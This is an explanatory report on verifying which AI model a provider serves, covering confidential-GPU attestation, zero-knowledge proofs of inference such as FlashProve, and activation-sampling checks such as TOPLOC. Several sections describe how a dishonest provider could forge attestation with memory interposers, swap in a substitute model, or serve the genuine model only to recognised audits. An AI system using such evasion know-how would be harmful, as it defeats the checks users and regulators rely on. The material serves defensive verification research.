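*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares two models on one GPU at Google Cloud, with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced Mistral-7B's speed from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (units of text) per second, and that of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B from 994 to 820. Users also waited 22 and 28 percent longer, respectively, for the first token. The paper recommends that operators of similar servers reserve 15 to 25 percent more capacity.

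The slowdown is smaller with newer hardware and better-tuned software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent on a well-configured server with NVIDIA's B200, compared with 30 to 40 percent when the serving software kept its default settings. The GPU does arithmetic at nearly full speed, and the delay comes from communication, because each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. A test program that issued 181 commands one by one for each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them into one. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did not measure attestation or start-up time.

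*EnclaveX* (2026) also found that overhead on the H200 depended on workload. It was high for short inputs and small batches and shrank as the GPU had more to compute. Even a 20 percent loss is small compared with what a provider would save by serving a much smaller model, so cost alone is no longer a strong reason to refuse attestation.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Attestation assumes that nobody can extract the secrets inside a running server. Three research projects from 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, broke that assumption with interposers, devices that sit between a processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on the older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to recover attestation keys from fully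 updated Intel servers with DDR5 memory. On AMD's latest servers, they recovered a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the chip's attestation key. Someone with a stolen Intel key can forge reports that pass all the client's checks, including the check on M.

The same team passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer while running an AI workload without any protection. The GPU's report was genuine, but it was not bound to the virtual machine using the GPU. NVIDIA relies on the confidential virtual machine to provide that link, so forging the processor's report breaks it.

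In ordinary cloud use, the customer worries about hackers, other tenants and dishonest technicians, and a guarded data centre keeps most of them away from the hardware. A user who suspects model substitution worries about the provider, who may own the hardware and can open the case at any time. Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP's threat model treats the company that operates the hypervisor as untrusted and the company that houses the machine as trusted, although in today's clouds these are typically the same company. This is an odd assumption for model verification, because a provider willing to serve the wrong model for money has little reason not to tamper with its own server, and 1,000 dollars is a small investment if the fraud saves most of the computing bill. Chuang and colleagues also say that one leaked key can sign forged reports for any processor, so a provider would not need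 to attack every machine it owns.

Nobody had found TEE.fail in use outside the laboratory when The Hacker News (2025) covered its disclosure. That is some comfort, although a remote user would not notice a forged report that passes every check.

Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to recover the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Asad and colleagues report that a patch now blocks the first step of that attack. *Mior* (2026) forged valid SEV-SNP reports, also without physical access.

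The chip makers say that physical attacks are outside what they promised. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position, and AMD said it planned no mitigation. In a statement on the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) adds that it had explained in 2021 that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manuals support the vendors, since they exclude protection against physical attacks, but a verifier who suspects the machine's owner needs that protection.

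### What had changed by late 2026

No general repair exists for servers already in use. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update (a patch to the processor's built-in instructions) cannot change how the memory encryption works. The encryption lacks freshness, a guarantee that the processor reads the latest data rather than an old copy. Intel's earlier SGX technology for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and servers need up to a terabyte. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

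Partial measures have not worked well. AMD's firmware now checks at start-up for one kind of memory tampering and records the result in the report, but according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a cheap interposer has already evaded such a check. Intel recommended a stronger memory-integrity mode, available on its recent Xeon processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used a 159-dollar device to forge the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, even in that mode. A provider that wants to pass off the wrong model would likewise control its own virtual machine.

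Most replies therefore try to establish who has the machine. A standard report carries no evidence of where the processor is, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) observes, so a server in a guarded data centre and one in a garage can produce the same report. A host can fill the gap by signing a statement that a particular chip is in its custody. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, compared what hosts offered in the first half of 2026:

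| Host | Signed evidence of custody | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Yes, in the same document as the measurement | No encrypted memory; Amazon is the only root of trust |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a certificate for a virtual security chip | The hardware report measures Microsoft's own software layer, which outsiders cannot match to its published source |
| Google Cloud | None for TDX or SEV-SNP machines; yes for its managed container service | Anyone's Intel server could produce an equivalent TDX report |
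| OVH, OpenMetal | None | As for Google's TDX machines |

The tools have since improved. The review described Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let an owner sign a chip's unique identifier, as a specification without working software. Sakurai reports that by September Intel was shipping them with its attestation software for SGX and TDX. Sakurai's own TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a shared registry, sends people to confirm where a machine is located. This does not depend on the owner's word, but according to the review, visits to individual processors are unlikely to scale.

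A custody statement is only as trustworthy as its signer, so the verifier learns nothing about tampering if the provider under suspicion signs for its own data centre. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a third party with no reason to cheat either side host the machine, and suggests cloud companies for the role. This works for a provider that rents its servers, but not for a cloud company that sells answers from models on its own machines, because the host is then also the suspect.

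Operators can also restrict which machines they accept. According to the Ritual developer's review, every blockchain network that responded publicly to WireTap and TEE.fail either already controlled who could join or began to do so. A verifier of AI models could likewise keep a list of approved chips and reject a valid report from any other. If someone compromises a listed chip, the organisation that vouched for it can revoke its endorsement, which Sakurai expects to be faster than waiting for the chip maker. But someone has to discover first that the key was stolen, and Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the hardware or in an attacker's hands.

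The missing link between the GPU and the virtual machine can be partly established. Intel's Trust Authority, an online verification service, collects independent evidence from the processor and the GPU, but two genuine reports alone don't show that the devices are working together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a tighter design in which the virtual machine places the GPU's report inside its own TDX report, so that one signature covers both and nobody can swap the GPU's report afterwards. An attacker with the processor's attestation key could still forge a TDX report that contains a genuine GPU report from elsewhere. Intel announced in October 2026 that it would add trusted I/O, which extends protection to attached devices, to TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. That would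 strengthen the connection to the GPU, but a stolen attestation key would remain a problem.

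## Zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced an answer

A provider with a stolen attestation key can forge a report that passes every check. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference (running a model to get an answer) avoid this weakness because they require no trust in the provider's machine. The provider computes the answer on any hardware and attaches a proof that the committed model produced it. The user's program checks the proof with ordinary arithmetic. The proof is the most direct evidence available for the answer claim.

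Before taking requests, the provider publishes the model's architecture, A, and a commitment, C, to its weights. The architecture lists the layers, their sizes and the operations in each. A user then sends a prompt, x, and receives an answer, y. The proof establishes this statement:

There exist weights W such that W opens C and A(W, x) = y.

"W opens C" means that committing to W yields C. A short commitment has many possible openings in principle, so practical systems prove the slightly stronger claim that the provider *knows* such weights. The verifier sees A, x, y and C. The provider keeps secret W and all the intermediate numbers, together called the witness.

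An honest provider can always produce a proof that passes (completeness), and a proof of a false statement passes only with negligible probability (soundness). The proof reveals nothing about the witness (zero knowledge), and checking it takes far less work than running the model (succinctness). A system with all these properties is called a zkSNARK, a "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", if its proof is a single message.

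### From a network to exact equations

Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds after each operation. Two GPUs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums. Proof systems need exact equations, so they use integers modulo a large prime, p.

Quantisation converts the model's weights and activations to integers. At a scale of 100, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an activation of 1.20 becomes 120. Their product, 4,440, represents 0.444 at a scale of 10,000. To return to the original scale, the model divides by 100 and rounds to 44. The proof must cover this rounding too, because a provider that could choose how to round could manipulate the result.

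The integer model differs slightly from the floating-point model it came from, so the two may output different words when two candidates have almost the same score. Model identity includes numerical precision, so a provider should state that it serves the integer version. If an honest provider serves one version but tries to generate proofs with the other, some of its answers will have no valid proof.

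### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products. The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check one without repeating it. Suppose the model multiplies activations X by weights W to get Y (a semicolon starts a new row):

X = [1 2; 3 4]  
W = [5 6; 7 8]  
Y = [19 22; 43 50]

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Each matrix then has a simple polynomial that returns its entries at those positions:

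X(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k  
W(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j  
Y(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

For example, Y(1, 1) = 50. The polynomials also have values at positions outside the matrix, such as i = 3, and the rule for multiplying matrices still holds there:

Y(i, j) = X(i, 0)·W(0, j) + X(i, 1)·W(1, j)

The check then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks i = 3 and j = 2 at random and computes Y(3, 2) = 121.
2. The provider sends the polynomial g(k) = X(3, k)·W(k, 2) = 49 + 21k + 2k².
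3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
4. The verifier picks k = 5 at random, computes g(5) = 204, and checks that this equals X(3, 5)·W(5, 2) = 12 × 17.

Suppose the provider claims that the last entry of Y is 51. The polynomial for Y gains a term ij, so the verifier now expects 127 at (3, 2). The true g adds up to 121, so the provider has to send a false one. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so a k chosen at random from p values fails to reveal the difference with probability at most 2/p. The provider also escapes detection if the verifier picks i = 0 or j = 0, which adds at most another 2/p. With p near 2³¹, as in some recent systems, the total is about one in 500 million. Those systems draw their random values from a larger set to reduce the error further.

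The verifier in step 4 needs W(5, 2) but doesn't have W, so the provider opens the commitment at that point to prove that the committed weights give 17. In a zero-knowledge version, the provider also adds random masks so that the 17 reveals nothing about W.

The other value, X(3, 5) = 12, is a claim about the layer's input. That input is the previous layer's output, so checking the previous layer starts from this claim. GKR systems, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, work backwards like this from the answer to the prompt, which the verifier knows.

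The savings grow with matrix size. Directly multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. Sum-check needs only 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms in the sum and 4,096 is 2¹². The provider still has to compute the product and pass over the data again to build its messages.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes an alternative to sum-check, a matrix proof in which the number of equations grows as *an* + *nb* for an *a*-by-*n* input and an *n*-by-*b* weight matrix. For 1,024 tokens and a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, that is about 21 million equations, compared with 17 billion multiplications to compute the product. The provider can also reuse the part of the proof that concerns the weights.

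### Lookup tables for softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and models use it throughout. It requires exponentials, which take many additions and multiplications to express, so proof systems use a public table of input and output pairs instead. The provider commits to every pair it used, and a *lookup argument* proves that all of them appear in the table.

For two scores of 0 and −1, at a scale of 1,000, the table gives exponentials of 1,000 and 368, which add up to 1,368. The first probability is therefore 1,000 / 1,368. To avoid division, the provider supplies the quotient in thousandths, 730, and the remainder, 1,360. The verifier uses equations to check that 730 × 1,368 + 1,360 = 1,000,000, and another lookup to check that the remainder is less than 1,368.

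*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) replaces exact functions with tables of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, entries. The average error for GELU, a function common in language models, was 0.026 percent. In Wang's tests, using the tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001, so they had almost no effect on quality.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the matrix example, the verifier picked i, j and k after the provider had committed itself. This back-and-forth is inconvenient for a service with millions of users, and it convinces only the person who asked the questions. The Fiat–Shamir method, from 1986, replaces each random choice with a hash of everything so far:

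challenge = H(A ‖ C ‖ x ‖ y ‖ messages so far)

The provider can't choose a message to suit the challenge, because any change to the message changes the challenge. The whole exchange becomes one file that anyone can check later. Including the prompt x and the answer y in the hash ties the file to them.

Replacing the live verifier with a hash lets a dishonest provider retry in private. A cheat that works once in 500 million attempts would almost certainly fail against a live verifier who allows one attempt, but with hashing the provider can try billions of variations and publish the one that passes. Designers therefore aim for about 128 bits of security, meaning that a successful cheat should take around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

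### Why proving is slow

In the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) name four causes of slow proving: the arithmetic, the size of the witness, the commitments and the movement of data. GPUs are fastest with numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Proof systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, or about 256 bits if they rely on elliptic curves, and until recently they did not use the GPU's fastest matrix circuits. The witness is large because it includes every activation and table lookup. The provider must commit to all of it, and move it in and out of the GPU when it exceeds the GPU's memory. Which of the four slows proving most depends on the proof system and the length of the input.

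According to the survey, zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. That time covers only reading a text. Generating a reply requires one step for each new token, and proving each step separately would repeat most of the work.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this repetition by proving the whole output sequence at once. The paper reports 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3, with proofs that take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. But both models are tiny, at 124 million and 270 million weights. The paper also describes zkLLM as covering only particular components, such as softmax, whereas Xia and colleagues list it as proving a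 full pass, so the older figure may overstate zkLLM's performance.

In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build proofs for individual operations, which developers can combine for different architectures without designing a new system each time. The design is fully non-interactive, and Yang and colleagues describe its efficiency as competitive with the best interactive protocols.

### How FlashProve works

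In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that applied these proofs to a model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a defence against routing services that swap models and against intruders who alter the outgoing text. The team included researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system.

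The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture of experts*. In each of its expert layers, a router picks one of 128 specialised blocks for each token, and another block processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights. FlashProve records and proves only the computation in the blocks that ran. It also proves that the router chose correctly, without revealing which block it picked. Without that check, a provider could send every token through the same block.

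The provider first encodes the weights and computes the commitment, which takes about 39 minutes. Each user downloads about 6.5 megabytes of setup data once and can reuse it for every later request.

The commitment hides the model's weights, but only for a limited number of proofs. Each batch of proofs reveals a few positions of the encoded weights, and the random padding that disguises them eventually runs out. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing proof system, puts FlashProve's limit at 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider needs a new commitment. One GPU running continuously would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a large service with thousands of GPUs could reach it within a day.

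The provider returns each answer before proving it. Separate hardware later repeats the computation, records every matrix product, rounding step and lookup, and produces the proof. The user doesn't have to wait for the proof to get an answer, but may act on a tampered answer before learning that its proof is missing. If an intruder has used the answers to smuggle out secrets, the check fails only after the secrets have leaked.

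### Speed, size and cost

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, although the text is only a few kilobytes. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary computer is enough. The provider's machine needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory because the weights do not fit on the GPU, and the program loads them a few layers at a time.

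According to the Chinese news report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), which draws on the technical report, a single request took about 58 seconds to prove, or 17.6 tokens per second. A batch of 24 took 223 seconds, or just over 9 seconds each. Batching helps because the requests share one set of queries to the committed weights. Xia and colleagues measured a related effect in proofs of fine-tuning, where the overhead of opening the weights hardly changed as the input grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Larger batches add little speed. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 64 reached 123 tokens per second but was unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

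The systems ran different models on different hardware with different settings, so the following speeds give only orders of magnitude. VerInf is an earlier open-source system for the same model as FlashProve.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 2.9 | Server processor |
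| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 0.02 | One DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer |
| FlashProve, one request | Llama 4 Maverick | 17.6 | One H100 GPU |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | One H100 GPU |

VerInf took 14.3 hours to produce a 93.6-gigabyte proof for 1,000 tokens, and checking the proof took another 17.7 hours. A faster system than FlashProve may already exist. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that reports 53 tokens per second for single requests to Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, on one H100, which is three times FlashProve's single-request rate.

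Proving with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. These ratios are for the stage in which the model reads its prompt, processing many tokens together. Ordinary inference is less efficient when the model writes its reply one token at a time, so the ratio would probably be lower for requests with short prompts and long replies.

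At these ratios, few providers will prove every answer. Proving one request in a thousand would add an affordable 7 to 9 percent to the computing bill. The user or auditor should pick the requests after receiving the answers, when the provider can no longer change them. If one answer in ten came from another model, the chance that 50 random picks would include none of the substituted answers is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. If the provider cannot prove a chosen answer, the user or auditor has reason to suspect a substitution.

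### What one FlashProve proof covers

The prototype accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, including the prompt and the reply. Many everyday requests are longer, especially those that include documents or code. In the main test, each proof covered a single output token, showing that the committed model gave the highest score to the token directly after the prompt. The 110 tokens per second are therefore mostly prompt tokens, with only one verified output token per request.

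The team also tested proofs that check every token of the reply. Proving time did not measurably change, because the model's computation over the window is the same in both cases. The rate was 39.1 tokens per second, counting only reply tokens.

*Greedy decoding* chooses the highest-scoring token every time. Most chat services instead sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. FlashProve does not check sampling, so it cannot confirm that a service drew its tokens fairly. It also accepts a reply that the provider cut short, so a customer who pays for complete answers should check that the last token is the model's end marker.

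*Sable* fills both gaps. Its proofs cover every token, the stopping rule and, if the service samples, the random draws. The statement includes a seed that determines those draws, and the verifier's program can check that each token follows from the seed and the model's probabilities. The user should supply the seed, or both sides should generate it jointly, because a provider that could try many seeds could choose the reply it preferred.

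*Sable* gives up zero knowledge. It is designed for auditors of open models, and its proofs would expose a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. It is also slower than FlashProve on comparable models. Its proofs for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B take 6 to 11 times as long per active weight. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) addresses verifiable inference for commercial services.

FlashProve converts a third party's 4-bit copy of Maverick to integer arithmetic, whereas the vLLM comparison used 8-bit floating-point numbers. 孙 lists differences in arithmetic among FlashProve's limitations. A provider that wants its proofs to match its answers has to serve the integer model or accept some false rejections. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed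 research agenda".

Anthropic also suggests using the proofs for regulation, for example to show that a company's chips were running approved models. A proof can establish that certain inference took place, but it cannot rule out that the company trained another model on other machines or answered other users with a model it never mentioned. Similarly, a developer could prove that a model searched a piece of software for a million tokens and found no flaw, but the software may still have one, or the developer may have chosen not to report an earlier search.

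### Proving one layer at a time

NanoZK divides the proof by layer. A single set of equations for even GPT-2 would exceed a billion, and the provider would have to hold them all in memory. Wang instead produces a separate proof for each layer and links them with a chain of hashes:

c_ℓ = H(c_{ℓ−1} ‖ B_ℓ ‖ ℓ)

B_ℓ is a hiding commitment to the output activations of layer ℓ. The proof for that layer shows that applying the layer's weights to the activations committed in B_{ℓ−1} produces those committed in B_ℓ. The weights must also match a public Merkle root. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that each layer's input commitment is the previous layer's output commitment. Otherwise, a provider could combine valid proofs from different requests.

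Wang proves that the soundness errors add:

ε_total ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_{L+1} + 2(L + 2)·δ

L is the number of layers, and the two extra proofs cover the input and output stages. The last term allows for the tiny probability, δ, that someone breaks the hash function or the commitments. If a false computation is accepted, then at the first layer where it departs from the true one, either the proof passed although its statement was false, or two different sets of activations share a commitment. The provider can choose which layer to attack, so the bound adds the errors from all of them.

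With 32 layers and 128-bit security, the errors add up to at most 102 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, which is negligible. But if each of the 34 proofs had an error of 1 percent, the bound would be 34 percent. The errors add because each proof in NanoZK covers a different layer, so a good proof for layer 5 is no evidence about layer 6. In random checks of file blocks, the errors multiply because each draw is another chance to catch the same bad file.

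Checking only some layers saves an auditor time but weakens the guarantee. Wang ranks GPT-2's layers by how strongly the output depends on their weights. The top half accounts for 64.7 percent of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3 percent for a random half. A provider who knows which layers the auditor will skip can confine its changes to those, so Wang requires the auditor to keep the selection secret or accept that changes will be detected only with some probability.

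NanoZK's proofs are small, at about 83 kilobytes for 12 layers, but Wang has not tested the system on a large model. The largest complete layer in the tests had a width of 128 and took 94 seconds on one processor. GPT-2's layers have a width of 768, and Wang projects about 14 minutes for all twelve on a GPU. NanoZK also relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could do, while FlashProve relies on hash functions, which should withstand one. NanoZK's layered structure and additive bound are more useful contributions than its speed.

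### When the commitment is to the wrong weights

All these proofs establish only that the committed model produced the answer. If a provider advertises Llama 4 Maverick but commits to a retrained copy with the same architecture, every proof passes, because the retrained weights did produce every answer and the statement being proved doesn't refer to Meta's weights. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a valid proof also doesn't establish how much computation the provider did, so a model may use far less computation than its declared size suggests.

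For open models, the remedy is to check the commitment against the published weights. *Sable* commits to the weights with a plain Merkle root, which anyone can recompute from the published file. FlashProve's hiding commitment does not allow this directly. A provider of an open model could release the random padding publicly, or at least to an auditor, so that others can rebuild the commitment. It could also prove that the hidden weights match a public root.

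The reference has to be the integer version that the proof uses. A third party converted Meta's release to 4-bit, and that version was then converted to integers to produce FlashProve's test model. Liu and Tsai could not rebuild published 4-bit files from the inputs recorded for them, which shows how easily reproduction can fail. Unless each conversion is exactly reproducible, somebody has to sign the integer file and vouch for its origin.

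A closed model has no public reference, so users must rely on an auditor's signed statement about the commitment. A user who later receives a proof against that commitment knows that the answer came from the model the auditor tested.

Inspecting the weights is also the best way to detect an exaggerated model size. For open models, a reference to the known weights is enough, since anyone can inspect them. For closed models, the auditor can look for layers that do no useful work. A user who only wants the tested model's answers still gets them, however efficiently the provider computes them, but an exaggerated size could harm a customer who pays by model size or a regulator whose rules depend on it.

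### When the program differs from the protocol

Even when a protocol is proven sound, the software that implements it may contain errors. One missing comparison in the verifier's code could make it accept every false proof. To reduce this risk, FlashProve's team wrote its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument, and used it to prove completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

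FlashProve comes with a fast C++ verifier for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean. According to Pogorelec, a proof in Lean shows that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is reassuring for ordinary proofs, but an attacker would look for an unusual one that the tests did not include.

The team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but only a person can judge whether those definitions describe the intended protocol. For instance, if the definitions omitted the check on the router's choice, the proof would still be valid but would establish a weaker claim. The repository includes an interactive visualiser to help reviewers read the Lean statements.

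Rahul Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, had encountered this problem in an earlier project. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to write Lean proofs for thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. Dalal considered the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review.

The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified. This is mainly a risk to the provider, because a faulty prover could leak information about the weights. The user is less exposed because soundness depends on the verifier, and a faulty prover will usually produce proofs that fail verification.

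For routine requests, verifiers can rely on the C++ program and use the Lean one to recheck a random share and every disputed case. Requiring both programs to accept is safer still when a delay of 17 seconds or several minutes is acceptable, as in a regulator's audit. Independent experts should review the Lean statements once for each release. Engineers have begun to translate the running code of other proof systems into Lean automatically, which lets the theorem cover the program itself and removes one place where the versions can diverge.

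### When hashing breaks a sound protocol

The security argument for Fiat–Shamir assumes that the hash function returns truly random values. A real hash function is a fixed public program, so the argument does not always hold. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that an attacker who designs the computation can make a standard GKR-based system accept proofs of false statements after the Fiat–Shamir step, even though the system is sound when a live verifier asks the questions.

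This does not show that other systems are broken, and the condition about who designs the computation suggests a defence. The verifier should require a standard architecture specified by someone other than the provider, and reject one with unexplained operations. Fixing the weights through an outside reference removes most of the provider's remaining freedom. With a closed model, the provider still chooses the weights, so the protection is weaker.

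Designers can also choose a hash function too complex for the proved computation to evaluate, or a proof system with a security argument for the particular hash it uses. For a few important audits, the simplest remedy is to omit Fiat–Shamir. The auditor sends fresh random challenges during the proof, and the provider has one attempt at each. Only people who trust that the auditor chose the challenges honestly can rely on the resulting record, but that is enough for a regulator checking a provider for its own purposes.

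## Committing to internal activations and checking a sample

Proving an answer with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it. An auditor who has the model's weights can get weaker evidence with far less computation. The provider records some of the model's activations, and the auditor reruns the model on the same text and checks that the activations match. Two models that output the same word still compute different activations, so comparing activations can reveal a substituted model within a few tokens, where comparing text would take hundreds.

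Like a zero-knowledge proof, checking a sample of committed activations tests the answer claim. But the evidence for its reliability is error rates that researchers measured on particular substitute models, and an untested substitute may pass the check more often.

### Commit, challenge, open

Take a model whose last layer produces 4,096 activations per token, and a reply of 1,000 tokens. The exchange has four steps.

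1. The provider saves the activations for every token, builds a Merkle tree with one leaf per token, and sends the root along with the answer.
2. The verifier picks ten of the 1,000 positions at random.
3. The provider opens those ten, sending the activations and the ten hashes that connect each leaf to the root.
4. The verifier checks the hashes, runs the claimed model on the prompt and reply, and compares the activations at the ten positions.

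At two bytes per number, the full record is 8.2 megabytes, and the provider sends 82 kilobytes of it plus the hashes. It must store the rest until the verifier has had time to request it. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that the last-layer activations for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take up 6.7 terabytes for a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Most protocols therefore compress the record.

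The rerun is faster than the original run because the verifier already has the whole reply and can process every position in a single pass, known as prefill, instead of one token at a time. Ong and colleagues put the speed-up at as much as 100 times. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports three to five times the throughput in practice, which is a safer figure for planning an audit budget.

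### Why the provider must commit first

SVIP, a 2024 protocol, also uses the model's internal state, but the verifier requests the evidence after the provider has served the answer. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes how the provider returns a secret projection of a hidden state (one layer's activations) on demand. Nothing ties that projection to the computation that served the user, so a provider can run the genuine model for the verifier's questions and a cheaper one for everyone else. A more precise fingerprint would not prevent this. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) adds that SVIP needs a trusted intermediary to hand out secrets and to keep replacing them before the provider can work them out.

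Liu compared the two orders on eleven substitutes for two small models. An SVIP-style check accepted all eleven, while a check with a prior commitment rejected them all. Liu built the SVIP-style check and let each cheating provider answer it from the genuine model, so the result illustrates the logic of the flaw but does not measure SVIP's own software.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) extends the same idea to the auditor's identity. With every answer, the provider returns a commitment to the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to candidate tokens. The auditor sends requests like any customer, and reveals itself and demands a proof only after the answer and commitment have arrived. Even for the largest open models, the provider must log only about a kilobyte per token. The auditor's requests must still look ordinary, because Bruckner's filtering providers would run the right model for any request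 they recognised as a test. Users can avoid this by submitting their own past requests for audit.

### Why honest records never match exactly

Honest reruns differ because of rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a processor rounds to bf16 after every step, then (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each 1 is rounded away, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

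A GPU adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software version, the number of GPUs that share the model, and how many other customers' requests are in the same batch. Prefill also orders the work differently from token-by-token generation, so a verifier who reruns a reply gets slightly different numbers even on the same machine. In mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in the batch can also change which experts process a token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B, given the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding, produced 80 different replies.

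This rules out the simplest check, in which the verifier hashes its own activations and compares the hash with the provider's. Ong and colleagues make this objection to an earlier system, VeriSplit. The Merkle tree in the four steps above avoids this problem because the verifier uses it only to confirm that the provider opened what it had committed to. The verifier compares the activations with its rerun numerically and has to decide how large a difference to accept.

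### TOPLOC and the size of the tolerance

TOPLOC keeps only the activations that rounding affects least. Rounding errors matter most where two large numbers nearly cancel and leave a small one, so the method takes the 128 largest values in the last layer, once every 32 tokens. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, so it doesn't need to record their positions separately. This takes 258 bytes, versus 262 kilobytes for the full activations of 32 tokens.

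The verifier reruns the model, finds its own 128 largest values and compares them with the provider's. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The verifier counts how many exponents match and, where they do, measures how far apart the mantissas are.

Ong and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 prompts with four models of 8 to 70 billion weights. The check accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from the other three. It also caught three altered system prompts, including a short one that told the model to praise tacos, because the verifier used the provider's declared prompt in its rerun. This kind of check could have exposed the altered Grok prompts.

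The limits have to allow for honest variation. Across A100 and 4090 GPUs, the worst honest run had a mean mantissa difference of 6.3 against a limit of 10, and the worst median was 4 against a limit of 8. Any alteration that moves the activations by less than the limits will therefore pass. A different model moves them much further than that, but coarser arithmetic may not. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and expect to tell them apart reliably only if the verifier uses the same hardware and attention software as the provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that the same honest variation defeats checks on a model's log probabilities.

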